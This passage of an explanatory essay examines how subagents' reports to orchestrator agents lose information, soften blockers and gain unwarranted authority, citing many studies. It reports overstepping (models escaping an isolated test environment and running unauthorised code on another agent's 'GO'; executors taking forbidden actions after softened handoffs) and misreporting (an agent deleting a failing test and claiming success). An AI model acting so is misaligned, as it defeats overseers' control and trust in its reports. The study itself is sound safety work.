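The experiment passed notes from each agent to its successor on the same task, not from a subagent to an orchestrator, and Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. A single report written from a subagent's own context is also closer to summarising once, which is less harmful than summarising repeatedly. Summaries of summaries arise when subagents have subagents of their own, or when a product compacts the orchestrator's context more than once. The results suggest that the original record is most needed in these cases.

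### When thinking harder about a report can't help

An orchestrator that doubts its plan can reread the reports or go back to the material behind them. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two mathematically. Specialists each read one record and send a short report to a coordinator, which has to produce a complete plan and can open any record at a cost. If *H* is everything the coordinator has received so far, its chance of failure is

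*V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*)

*V*(*H*) is the chance that a planner fails even when it makes the best possible use of *H*, and *e*(*H*) is the extra risk from using *H* badly. The coordinator can reduce *e*(*H*) by rereading the same reports, but it needs new information to reduce *V*(*H*).

Ao and colleagues tested this with language models on eight small scheduling problems. A planner working only from the reports got five right, as did a reviewer that checked its plan against the same reports. A reviewer that could open the records got all eight right, using 2.25 extra reads on average. Eight cases are few, but the researchers also calculated the best possible decision for each set of reports. The planner and the first reviewer had made that decision every time, so more reasoning would not have raised their chances.

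How often the coordinator has to go back depends on what the specialists choose to report. In one family of problems from the same paper, a centre has 100 appointments and is one provider short. Each appointment has a 10 percent chance that some outside provider is free to take it, and that provider could be any of 100 people. Each specialist can give only one yes-or-no answer, either on whether a particular provider is free or on whether anyone is. Reports about particular providers let the coordinator finish at once about one time in ten, the most that any choice of reports can achieve, but it has to open about nine records on average. If the specialists report whether anyone is free, the coordinator almost never finishes at once but needs to open at most one record. A brief that asks only for an answer the orchestrator can use immediately may therefore leave it with many more records to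 open when no such answer arrives.

All of these results assume accurate reports. They show the harm caused by what a report leaves out, and a wrong or overconfident report adds to that harm. An orchestrator that trusted the claim about the recommendation supplier could use its reports perfectly and still give up a condition it could have met.

### A worked example

We can calculate the harm from false certainty in a simple case. Suppose a subagent views a recommendations panel as three visitors, none of them logged in, and reports as fact that every customer sees the same recommendations. The claim is 60 percent likely to be true.

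The orchestrator has two plans. Under plan A, the shop keeps a copy of the panel on its own server and shows it immediately. If the finding is true, the page is fast and looks the same as before, which is worth 10 to the owner. If it is false, customers see recommendations meant for someone else, and the work is worth 0. Under plan B, the orchestrator rewrites the way the panel loads. This takes longer, but it works and is worth 7.5 whether or not the finding is true.

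The orchestrator could also check the finding before it chooses, by comparing the panel across a sample of customer accounts. This costs 1 and, to keep the sum simple, always gives the right answer. It would then use plan A if the finding is true and plan B if it is false:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7.5 − 1 = 8

| Choice | Value if the finding were certain | Value at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 6 |
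| Plan B | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Check, then choose | 9 | 8 |

An orchestrator that believes the report picks plan A and expects 10, but gets 6 on average, the lowest figure in the last column. It also has no reason to check the finding, because it considers the finding certain and checking would only reduce the expected 10 to 9.

If the report had included the 60 percent figure, the orchestrator could have gained 1.5 by switching to plan B, or 2 by checking the finding first. With these values, checking is the best choice when the finding is between 40 and about 87 percent likely. Below that range, it is better to choose plan B without checking, and above it, plan A. A confidence score would therefore help only if it were roughly right. If the subagent had claimed 90 percent, plan A would have looked worth 9 and checking 8.75, so the orchestrator would have made the same mistake.

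### Whether checking defeats the purpose of delegation

Including all the evidence in each report would fill the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation was supposed to keep out, and a crowded context can cause errors of its own. *LProp* (2026), a paper on carrying uncertainty through an agent's successive steps, describes this tradeoff. A bare uncertainty score takes little computation to pass on but omits the alternatives an agent would need to revise its judgement later, while a detailed description adds computation to every later step.

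The objection is right about passing everything up, but the evidence can be available outside the orchestrator's context. Liu recommends storing the raw record elsewhere and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Some products already keep the necessary records; Claude Code, for example, saves each subagent's transcript.

The report needs only a few more words. In the worked example, the subagent could have written, "All three visitors I tried saw the same panel, but none was logged in. Comparing twenty customer accounts would settle it." The orchestrator could then see what the claim rests on, how it might be wrong, and roughly how much work a check would take. Liu's results don't count against this kind of note, because the instructions that failed there were meant to preserve rules that the writers hadn't worked out, whereas this subagent already has the information that it tried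 three visitors.

The orchestrator can then check very selectively. A finding isn't worth checking if the orchestrator would do the same thing whether or not it was true. When several checks are possible, their order also matters. Ao and colleagues give the example of a planner that needs one more resource. One source certainly has it but takes 10 units of effort to read, while another has it with 90 percent probability and takes 1. Starting with the less certain source takes 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units on average, a fifth of the effort of going straight to the certain one.

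The problem is harder when a subagent doesn't realise that it may be guessing, because its report will then contain no warning. The orchestrator can't rely on stated confidence, but it can consider what it would do if it believed the finding. If it would drop part of the user's request, as with the claim that the panel can't load in under two seconds, a check usually takes little effort compared with the harm a mistake could do. The orchestrator can give the check to a new subagent, which reads the original test results or repeats the test from a faster server, so the evidence stays out of the orchestrator's context. The new subagent will also return a summary, but it will be based on the evidence instead of the earlier report.

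## How the wording of a report changes the problem being solved

Checking a report can expose false statements, but an orchestrator can confirm every finding and still misunderstand its task, because framing affects which facts the orchestrator notices, which it reads first and which it never sees. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) describes framing in news as selective emphasis and omission, and subagents' reports have both.

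Suppose the subagent in the checkout case has learned two things besides the timings. The recommendation panel fetches a new list of products on every visit, and one order in ten includes a product from it. The subagent could write either of these reports:

> The recommendation panel is the problem. It takes 2.3 of the page's 4.1 seconds, more than the images and the server combined. Without it, the page would load in 1.8 seconds.

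> The images and the server take 1.8 seconds together, which is within the target. The recommendation panel adds 2.3 seconds because it fetches a new list on every visit. One order in ten includes a product from the panel.

Both reports are accurate, and repeating the measurements would confirm them. An orchestrator that reads the first is likely to see its task as removing a slow part, and may ask for the panel's removal in its next brief. If it reads the second, it is more likely to see the task as delivering the same recommendations sooner, and may ask for a way to store the list.

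An orchestrator might correct for misleading emphasis, such as calling the panel "the problem", by rereading the first report. But because that report omits how customers use the panel, the orchestrator would have to go back to the subagent or the evidence to find out.

### What agents leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages to developers with logs of what the agents had done in 5,851 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median message made four claims, and on average a message referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. Any short message has to leave most actions out, so this is not a sign of dishonesty, but what the reader knows depends largely on what the agent chooses to mention.

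The researchers also tested whether the messages resembled the agent's announced plan more than its actual work. In general they didn't, but the further the work departed from the plan, the more the message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work, with a correlation of 0.55. An orchestrator that read such a message might believe a subagent's first approach had succeeded when the subagent had abandoned it. The measure is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types, and these agents were writing to people rather than to an orchestrator.

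### From "must" to "maybe"

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how rewording affects what the next agent does. Each of its fictional office tasks contains a blocker, a condition that rules out some action until someone resolves it. In one task, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but nobody has given the security approval needed to share it outside the company.

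In each episode, a reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, another model call wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action. The executor could see the handoff and the task's goal but not the full policy. The main experiment covered 1,296 episodes on six model configurations, and the reviewer had identified the blocker correctly in every episode.

In the control episodes, the handoff passed the blocker on intact. In the others, conditions encouraged the model writing the handoff to rewrite the blocker in one of five ways. One handoff described the missing approval as a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

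Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as deactivated when the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out either the blocker itself or the details needed to act on it.

| How the handoff changed the blocker | Example | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed it over several stages | Approval for one ticket now seems to cover a copy of it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
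| Left the approval to a later agent | A named person's duty becomes an optional check | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | An expired exception becomes a reason to continue | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Placed it inside an existing plan | Removing confidential details seems enough preparation for sharing | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar past case | An old approval stands in for a new one | 38.3% | 24.2% |
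| Passed it on intact | The original blocker | 0% | 0% |

A blocker placed inside a plan looks like an adjustment to work that is already going ahead. In the matching control, the blocker came before the plan in the handoff, and no blockers were lost.

Compressing the handoff deactivated the most blockers, nearly all of them, but executors then chose the forbidden action about half as often as when the handoff left the approval to a later agent. One possible reason is that a compressed handoff only leaves information out, while one that defers the approval can make it look as though someone has already given permission.

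### Information that is present but no longer governs

The executor in the vendor example knew that the approval was missing but had lost the connection between that fact and the rule against sending the summary. Sun and colleagues distinguish between semantic availability, which means that the information is still there, and operational preservation, which means that it still restricts what the next agent may do. A handoff can have semantic availability without operational preservation.

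They describe a blocker with four parts:

*z* = (*s*, *q*, *o*, *f*)

Here *s* is the instruction to stop, *q* is the condition to be met, *o* is whoever has the authority to resolve that condition, and *f* is a safe alternative in the meantime. In the vendor task, the agent must not send the summary (*s*) without approval (*q*) from the security reviewers (*o*), but it can request that approval now (*f*).

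In a test of repairs, 64 handoffs, most of them badly damaged, each went through the executor by two routes, for 128 runs per version. Without repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2 percent of runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2 percent. With all four parts restored, it recognised the blocker in 99.2 percent and never chose the forbidden action. The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe alternative, but this wasn't needed to eliminate forbidden actions, which also fell to zero in a version that left out the alternative and kept the old recommendation.

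A related test with newly written handoffs added each part separately. Adding only the unmet condition, which was the reason for stopping, reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2 to 73.4 percent, while adding only the instruction to stop reduced it to zero. An instruction alone is still a poor record, because a later agent wouldn't know what had to happen before work could continue.

When the executor's prompt asked it to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, even though the handoffs were unchanged. That protects one decision, but another agent that reads the same handoff without that instruction may still go wrong. An observer who saw only the executor's safe actions would have no reason to suspect a problem with the handoff.

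The rates of forbidden action depend partly on the experiment's rules, which required the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats. The rules therefore favoured going ahead once a handoff had turned a blocker into a caveat. The deactivation rates don't depend on those rules, because they measure the handoff itself. But they come from conditions designed to weaken blockers, so they can't show how often ordinary handoffs weaken them.

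The models also differed widely. Across all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7 percent of blockers and never chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its thinking mode deactivated 64.8 percent of blockers and chose the forbidden action in 58.3 percent of episodes. None of the models tested is among today's strongest.

### Whether this happens to reports going up

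The handoffs in this experiment went from a reviewer to an executor, whereas a subagent reports to the agent that assigned its work. An orchestrator usually has the user's request in its context, so a subagent's wording can't delete a condition stated there. The orchestrator can also ask a follow-up question or start another subagent, and it doesn't normally work under a rule that caveats never block action. The effect is therefore probably weaker for conditions in the user's request.

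This effect may be just as strong for limits that only a subagent has discovered. Suppose the payment files contain a note that the code is frozen until an audit ends, unless the finance manager approves a change. If the subagent reports, "The payment fix is ready, and we can clear it with finance after release," the orchestrator is in nearly the same position as the executor. The subagent could have preserved the limit by writing, "Don't change the live payment code before the audit ends unless the finance manager approves. I can test the fix on a copy until then."

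In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested a system of agents that checked bank customers for signs of money laundering. The orchestrator saw only what its subagents wrote. With Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, 22 of the 26 relevant facts that the agents discovered never reached the agent that needed them. With the stronger gpt-4.1-mini, only 1 of 18 was lost. A single agent doing the whole job lost none with either model.

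The omissions led to opposite mistakes. In one task, the report left out a fact that pointed to a company's hidden owner, so nobody checked that person. In the other, a customer shared a name with someone on a list of politically prominent people but had a different birth date and nationality. The report left out those differences, so the system treated the match as a risk. An orchestrator therefore can't correct for omissions just by becoming more cautious.

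This is better evidence about reports than the reviewer experiment, but it concerns missing facts rather than softened wording. The models also struggled with the job as a whole, completing only 8 of 596 episodes correctly and within the bank's rules. A direct test of the "must" to "maybe" effect would have subagents discover a blocker and report it to an orchestrator that could still change the plan.

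### Constraint drift

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of loss more broadly as constraint drift, which they define as a safety constraint losing its "operational force" as a multi-agent system works. A constraint has force if it is available when an agent acts, applies to the authority the agent is using, can be checked against the action's effects, and leaves a record that lets others reconstruct why the action was allowed.

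Constraints can weaken in memory, delegation, messages, or record-keeping, or under pressure to complete the task. In the paper's coding examples, a rule against deleting files outside the login module turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files, and permission to read a file becomes permission to edit it. In another example, an agent deletes a failing test and then reports success. The agent could truthfully say "All tests pass", but that would hide the deletion, which the user needed to know about.

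Constraint drift and goal drift overlap but are different. If an orchestrator stops treating the user's condition as binding, its working objective no longer matches what the user intended, so both occur. If a subagent breaks the condition while the orchestrator still aims to respect it, only constraint drift occurs.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured how well one kind of constraint, limits on who may see a piece of information, survives summarisation. They had models summarise conversations that contained useful facts and limits such as "for the scheduler only". In GPT-5-mini's 25-word summaries, the facts scored 0.997 for survival on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limits scored 0.690. Labelling the limits as instructions instead of context didn't reliably preserve them.

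In a separate test, another GPT-5-mini agent received a private fact with differently worded limits on disclosing it. The agent disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 cases with no limit and in 35 when told to "use discretion". "Please consider not disclosing" reduced that to 6, and an outright ban to 2. Most of the improvement came from naming the action to avoid, even politely. By the same logic, "please don't change the payment code before the audit ends" may work much better in a subagent's report than "be careful with the payment code".

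### Framing effects in language models

A framing effect occurs when different descriptions of the same situation lead people or models to decide differently. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested for this effect in 82 models from 11 families. Each model chose between A and B in an imaginary vote. Anyone who chose A would survive, while those who chose B would die unless enough others also chose B. One prompt said A was safe and B could be fatal. The other said everyone would survive if most people chose B.

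The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first prompt and 68.8 percent with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25 to 35 percent.

Wang and Zhang describe the two prompts as logically equivalent, but each leaves the reader to work out a different outcome: the first omits that everyone survives if B wins, and the second omits that A is always safe. The prompts therefore differ in what they omit as well as what they emphasize, much like the two checkout reports, and the experiment tests both together. The models also had to reply with a single letter, and an agent that can investigate might be harder to sway.

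Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, let agents write code and run as many analyses as they liked on artificial data, and changed only the description of the data. One dataset contained 20,000 health records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. GLM-5.2 concluded in every run that the exposure was harmful when the task called it alcohol, but in only 12 percent of runs when the task called it COVID-19 vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no conclusions were largely stable in two of the three subject areas.

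An analyst may reasonably use existing knowledge about alcohol, but someone who asked what the data showed would get an answer that depended partly on beliefs the agent never mentioned. In the medical task, Yang also found signs that some agents kept searching when a result conflicted with their expectations, and chose their final analysis based on those expectations.

If an orchestrator copies a subagent's description of a problem into the next brief, the wording can affect how the next subagent sees the problem. "Fix the third-party widget that is slowing down checkout" and "speed up the product recommendations" could refer to the same panel, but the first could lead the next subagent to see the panel as dispensable before reading any code.

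Details outside a report's text can affect its influence too. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator chose among answers from several subagents, and one subagent gave risky answers. Swapping the model names displayed for the subagents raised adoption of the risky answer from 56.2 to 70.8 percent. The order of reports may also matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes how models tend to adopt the vocabulary and line of argument of the first document they read. If orchestrators do the same, the report from the subagent that finishes first could shape how they understand the later ones.

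### Judging one's own search

How a subagent describes its progress depends on how well it can judge its own work. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 245 web searches that three people agreed had returned irrelevant results, so the right next step was to search again. The model saw each set of results in two versions, either in a conversation that showed it making the search itself or as outside information.

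All six general-purpose models did better with the outside information. GPT-4.1 chose to search again in 59.2 percent of cases when given outside information, but in only 20.4 percent after its own search. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 87.4 and 66.1 percent. The paper calls this inertia bias. When a model's answer was right in one version and wrong in the other, 91.9 percent of the mistakes were in the version with its own search.

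On 209 other searches, where opening a page was the right step, the same models did better with their own searches. So the models are biased towards carrying on, which helps when the search is going well and hurts when it isn't. The study tested mostly older models, and only on search and mathematics.

A subagent with this bias might describe a dead end as promising but incomplete, even if it isn't trying to put its role before the task. The orchestrator may then ask for more of the same work. It's possible that the orchestrator is biased too, because it wrote the brief and the report results from its own decision. But it might judge the report more objectively because another agent wrote it. The experiment doesn't show which happens.

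To address this, Zhang and colleagues gave the judgement to a separate model call that saw the task and the search results but not the history of the search. They also had a separate component check each step of the reasoning before the system answered. With GPT-4o, adding that check raised accuracy from 57.0 to 61.8 percent on GAIA, a set of difficult questions for AI assistants.

### What a fixed format can fix

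Developers could require every subagent to fill in the same form. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, compression that kept a fixed structure deactivated 27.8 percent of blockers and led to no forbidden actions, while compression over several stages deactivated 97.2 percent and had a forbidden-action rate of 31.9 percent. The *Proxifield* (2026) system uses a stricter format. Each bullet may make only one claim, each fact must come with a line copied word for word from the evidence, and plans and other reasoning go in separate bullets. A subagent following these rules could not report "The panel is the problem" as a fact.

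However, the subagent chooses which facts to include. The first checkout report could give an exact line from the measurements for every timing and still leave out that customers use the panel. *Proxifield*'s rules also require a single line to establish each fact, so they leave no obvious place for a pattern that appears only across several measurements.

Wang and colleagues found that a more structured format didn't always preserve more information. With GPT-5-mini, preservation of limits on the use of information scored 0.938 in a form with a set field for each type of content and 0.976 in ordinary text. With Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.847 and 0.939. DeepSeek-R1-32B did better with the form. A simpler template, which only separated facts from background, matched or beat ordinary text on all three models.

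The content of a field matters more than its presence. GPT-5-mini leaked nothing in 48 tests when Wang and colleagues supplied correct entries for who could see each fact, but it leaked in 44 when they reversed the entries. People had prepared the correct entries, whereas a subagent would have to write its own.

A form also can't ensure that the subagent reached its conclusions fairly. Yang's agents all gave their final answers in the same structured format, but their conclusions still changed with the label. Clearer instructions about the analysis itself reduced GLM-5.2's gap between alcohol and vaccination from 88 to 54 percentage points.

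A better form would ask for information that subagents tend to leave out, such as any limit the subagent discovered, with all four parts, and what the user would lose if the orchestrator followed the suggestion. In the checkout case, the subagent would probably mention the one order in ten if asked what the user would lose.

The orchestrator can also check whether a report's emphasis changed its plan by comparing plans made with and without that emphasis. It could give a fresh model call only the owner's request and the three delays. If the new plan keeps the panel and the old one removed it, the orchestrator should look again before anyone deletes anything.

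## Whether a subagent's proposal counts as an instruction

An orchestrator that reads a proposal still has to decide whether to act on it, but some early agents had no separate step for that decision. BabyAGI, a short Python program that the investor Yohei Nakajima released in 2023, ran on a task list and three prompts to a language model. The user supplied an objective and a first task, which was usually to develop a task list. The program then repeated the same loop:

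1. Take the first task off the list and ask the model to carry it out, given the objective and some context from earlier work.
2. Store the result.
3. Show the model the result, the objective and the unfinished tasks, and ask it to create new tasks based on the result.
4. Add the new tasks to the list.
5. Ask the model to reorder the whole list to suit the objective, without removing any tasks.

Suppose the objective had been the checkout request, and one result had included a suggestion to remove the recommendation panel. Step 3 could have turned that suggestion into a task, which step 5 could have moved down the list but not rejected. All three prompts included the objective, so the model might have left the suggestion out in step 3 because it didn't fit. But no step checked whether the user would allow a task. The original program could only produce text, so the mistake would have done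 little harm, but an orchestrator that can edit the shop's code needs a better rule.

### The current rules

Developers now tell their models how much authority a report has. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three types are Anthropic, operators (who build products with Claude) and users. A person or program counts as an operator or user because of its role in the conversation, so one Claude model can be a principal of another.

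An orchestrator is the operator, the user, or both for each subagent it starts, but a subagent is neither for the orchestrator. The orchestrator should therefore treat a subagent's output like a search result or a document, and any instructions in it as information. This includes formal requests to revise a subgoal, such as those PORCHESTRA's subagents can make. The rule also helps protect against instructions that an outsider has planted in something a subagent reads.

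An orchestrator that treats an instruction as information should still take it into account. In the constitution's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude shouldn't obey them, but it should consider them when it works out what its principals want. In the checkout case, the orchestrator can infer from "remove the panel" that a subagent with access to the timings thinks removal would work, but it can't infer whether the owner would accept it. The constitution also lets Claude trust a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website, but that is trust in the tool's accuracy, and a subagent that is right about every timing could still have no authority over what customers see.

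OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by source. Its own fixed rules came first, followed by system-level rules, developer instructions, user instructions and default guidelines. The lowest level, "No Authority", covered tool results, quoted text and messages written by a model. The ranking didn't include subagents by name, but their reports would most naturally belong there. The model was to ignore instructions at that level unless a higher-level instruction gave them authority, and not let such content affect how it interpreted higher-level principles.

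OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new version updates the ranking of instructions and adds guidance on context, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under this guidance, models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the guidance also covers context from tools. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 ranking is therefore probably still a fair guide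 to OpenAI's approach, though not necessarily to the current wording.

### The argument from authority

These rules support a short argument:

1. A subagent is not one of the orchestrator's principals.
2. Only a principal can set the orchestrator's goal.
3. Therefore, a subagent's proposal cannot set the orchestrator's goal.

The first premise is true by default, but a principal can delegate. If the owner writes, "Do whatever the performance agent recommends," then an orchestrator that follows the recommendation is following the owner. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give an account of messages that explains this. They divide each message *m* into two parts, both of which depend on the whole context *C*:

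ψ<sub>I</sub>(*m*, *C*), the behaviour that the message calls for

ψ<sub>D</sub>(*m*, *C*), the content that the model processes without acting on it

In their example, a company's assistant must not share project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the email is only data and contains no instruction. If the user has asked the assistant to answer new emails, the same email contains an instruction to reply with the release date, which conflicts with the company's rule.

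A subagent's report can be data or carry an instruction, depending on what the owner asked for. "Remove the panel" is data if the owner asked for a list of options. If the owner asked the orchestrator to carry out the recommendations, it carries an instruction, but its authority comes from the owner's request, and the owner's other conditions still limit it. Kariyappa and Suh count an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what the principals authorised, even if nobody has forbidden it. By that definition, a proposal to repair the payment code conflicts with a request that covers only page speed.

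Whether the second premise is true depends on what "set" means. If it means "authorise", the premise follows from what a principal is, and the argument applies the entitlement test to subagents. If it means "cause", the premise is false, because anything in the orchestrator's context can affect what it does next. So the argument shows that a proposal can't entitle the orchestrator to adopt a new goal, but it doesn't rule out a proposal causing the orchestrator to adopt one.

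A proposal can also help the orchestrator recognise a goal that the principal already has. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a principal's deeper aims and unstated standards as well as the immediate request. A user who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By that reasoning, the orchestrator should tell the shop's owner about the failed payments. The orchestrator's authority to raise the matter comes from the owner, and the subagent's report is evidence that the owner would want to know.

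Authority usually matters less when a subagent proposes restraint. Askell and colleagues discuss text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the operator. If the text is a request for more caution, Claude can often just comply, since it would do the same if the user asked. An orchestrator could likewise follow a subagent's advice to leave the payment code alone until the audit ends, without checking whether the subagent had the authority to give it. However, advice to do less isn't always cautious. If a subagent recommended giving up on the two-second target, there would be less work to do, but the owner would lose the main thing they requested.

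### How a proposal gains authority in the next brief

Under the rules, a brief has authority and a report does not, so a subagent's proposal becomes an instruction if the orchestrator copies it from a report into a brief.

| Text | Reader | Status under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| First subagent's report: "Remove the recommendation panel" | Orchestrator | Information |
| Orchestrator's brief: "Remove the recommendation panel" | Second subagent | Instruction from a principal |
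| Second subagent's report: "I removed the panel as instructed" | Orchestrator | Information |

Askell and colleagues compare an operator to a relatively trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without being given reasons. Removing a panel from a web page is an ordinary task, and the second subagent has never seen the owner's condition about customers, so it has no reason to refuse. Claude Code puts a header above the first report marking it as lacking the user's authority, but that doesn't help here because the orchestrator's brief is a new message.

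In principle, the orchestrator can't pass on more authority than it has. The constitution lets operators extend users' permissions only up to the operator's own level, and the same limit should apply between an orchestrator and its subagents. The owner never allowed the orchestrator to remove the panel, so the brief can't make the removal legitimate. But the second subagent can't see that limit, so to it the brief appears to have the orchestrator's full authority.

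Delegation is arguably working as intended when an orchestrator compares a subagent's proposal with the user's request before accepting it. The decision is then the orchestrator's own, and subagents can reasonably follow the resulting brief, since they would be of little use if they questioned every one. But an orchestrator that pastes the proposal into its next brief without comparing them has done little more than BabyAGI did in steps 3 and 4. The two briefs may look identical, so the orchestrator has to check the proposal before writing the brief, while the proposal and the user's request are in the same context.

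The orchestrator could also tell the second subagent where the proposal came from. It might write, "The owner wants no visible changes. The timing agent suggested removing the panel, but the owner hasn't approved that. Prepare the removal on a test copy only." The second subagent could then object if it later received an instruction to change the live page. This would work only if models can keep track of statements with different authority in the same message.

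### How well models keep track of authority

Neither company claims that its models always follow its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons a model might not. For example, training can lag behind the Spec, and a model can learn the right behaviour for unintended reasons, then act differently in new situations.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested how well models follow an explicitly stated order of authority. Each of their 853 tasks contained instructions with numbered privilege levels, up to 12 in one task, and told the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction whenever two conflicted. In the coding tasks, one instruction might require indenting with tabs and another with four spaces. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent,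 although OpenAI had reported more than 99 percent for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with only two levels.

A model had to satisfy every winning instruction to pass. The coding tasks had six winning style rules on average, and a model that followed each of six independent rules 87 percent of the time would pass only about 43 percent of tasks. The models also did worse as the researchers added levels and conflicts while keeping the number of winning rules the same. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest.

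More reasoning helped some models a great deal. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9 percent at its high setting. But details that should make no difference also affected performance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ranks with scores that expressed the same order, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0.

An orchestrator that only has to rank its user above its subagents has an easier task than ranking many levels. The many-level results are more relevant to the long brief proposed above, or to a system in which subagents have their own subagents and each brief mixes the user's conditions with suggestions from several layers. The test labelled the levels, which may not happen in such a system. The test also put each conflict inside a single message and included no subagent reports, and stronger models have come out since.

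Kariyappa and Suh read models' written reasoning to find the first step at which compliance failed. A model has to identify the relevant instructions, work out which one takes priority, and then produce a response that follows it. Models generally broke the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions more often when more conversation separated them. In some of these cases, the reasoning no longer mentioned the earlier instruction. In others, the reasoning reached the right decision but the response didn't follow it, as when one model's reasoning included the requirement to keep a code secret and its response revealed the code.

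A simpler test showed that the model could still notice the conflict. A system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. With one exchange of unrelated conversation in between, the model kept to English in 61.7 percent of cases, and with eight exchanges it never did. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether there was a conflict, or whether an answer broke the rule, it answered correctly almost every time.

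Kariyappa and Suh used this to build two monitors. One looks for conflicts in the incoming message while the main model works, and the other reviews the draft response before it goes out. Across three models, the better monitor reduced failures on rule-following tasks by 81 to 99 percent. The conflicts in these tasks were between system prompts and users, so the size of the effect may not carry over to subagent reports. But a monitor could review an orchestrator's draft brief in the same way, with a separate model call that reads the owner's request and checks whether the brief asks for anything the owner ruled out.

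### The effect of a subagent's label

An orchestrator can give a subagent's advice weight that no principal gave it, because of the model name or family displayed beside the subagent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* showed this by swapping the names. Orchestrators in the same experiments often acted on risky advice that another subagent had contradicted. Hiding the labels helped more consistently than the other remedies tested.

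A label can be reasonable evidence of how capable a subagent is, and so of how far to trust its findings. But even the most capable subagent has no authority to waive the owner's conditions.

### Following advice that a model rates as bad

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which one agent took another's message for permission. OpenAI models in a security test had escaped their isolated environment. One of them reasoned that it should do no unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Then another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. That agent wasn't the first agent's principal and had no authority to give permission, but the first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!" and ran unauthorised code.

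The researchers then measured how easily an adviser could influence six models. The models had to find a safe game download among dangerous websites, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. At each step, the adviser, another model that had access to the right answer, sent a suggestion. The researchers had told the adviser either to help or to mislead, but they told the model being tested only that the suggestion came from an external adviser.

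Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged from 67.2 to 74.4 percent. Misleading advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Being good at a task didn't reliably protect a model from misleading advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks and 10 on the code tasks. These figures come from only 24 tasks, four of them website tasks, so differences between individual models may not mean much.

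Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the suggested actions from −1 (directly against the task's objective) to 1 (the best possible step). Actions from misleading advice averaged −0.473 and those from helpful advice 0.537. So the models could usually tell good advice from bad when asked, but often didn't use that judgement when choosing what to do. The researchers attributed this to naive trust. Gemma similarly noticed a problem when asked but otherwise overlooked it.

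An orchestrator might be less exposed than these agents, because most bad proposals from its subagents are honest mistakes. But it often has only the report to judge by, while the agents in the experiment could see the same websites, listings or code as the adviser. It may also expect more good faith from a subagent it started than from an outsider. The experiment did not test subagent reports.

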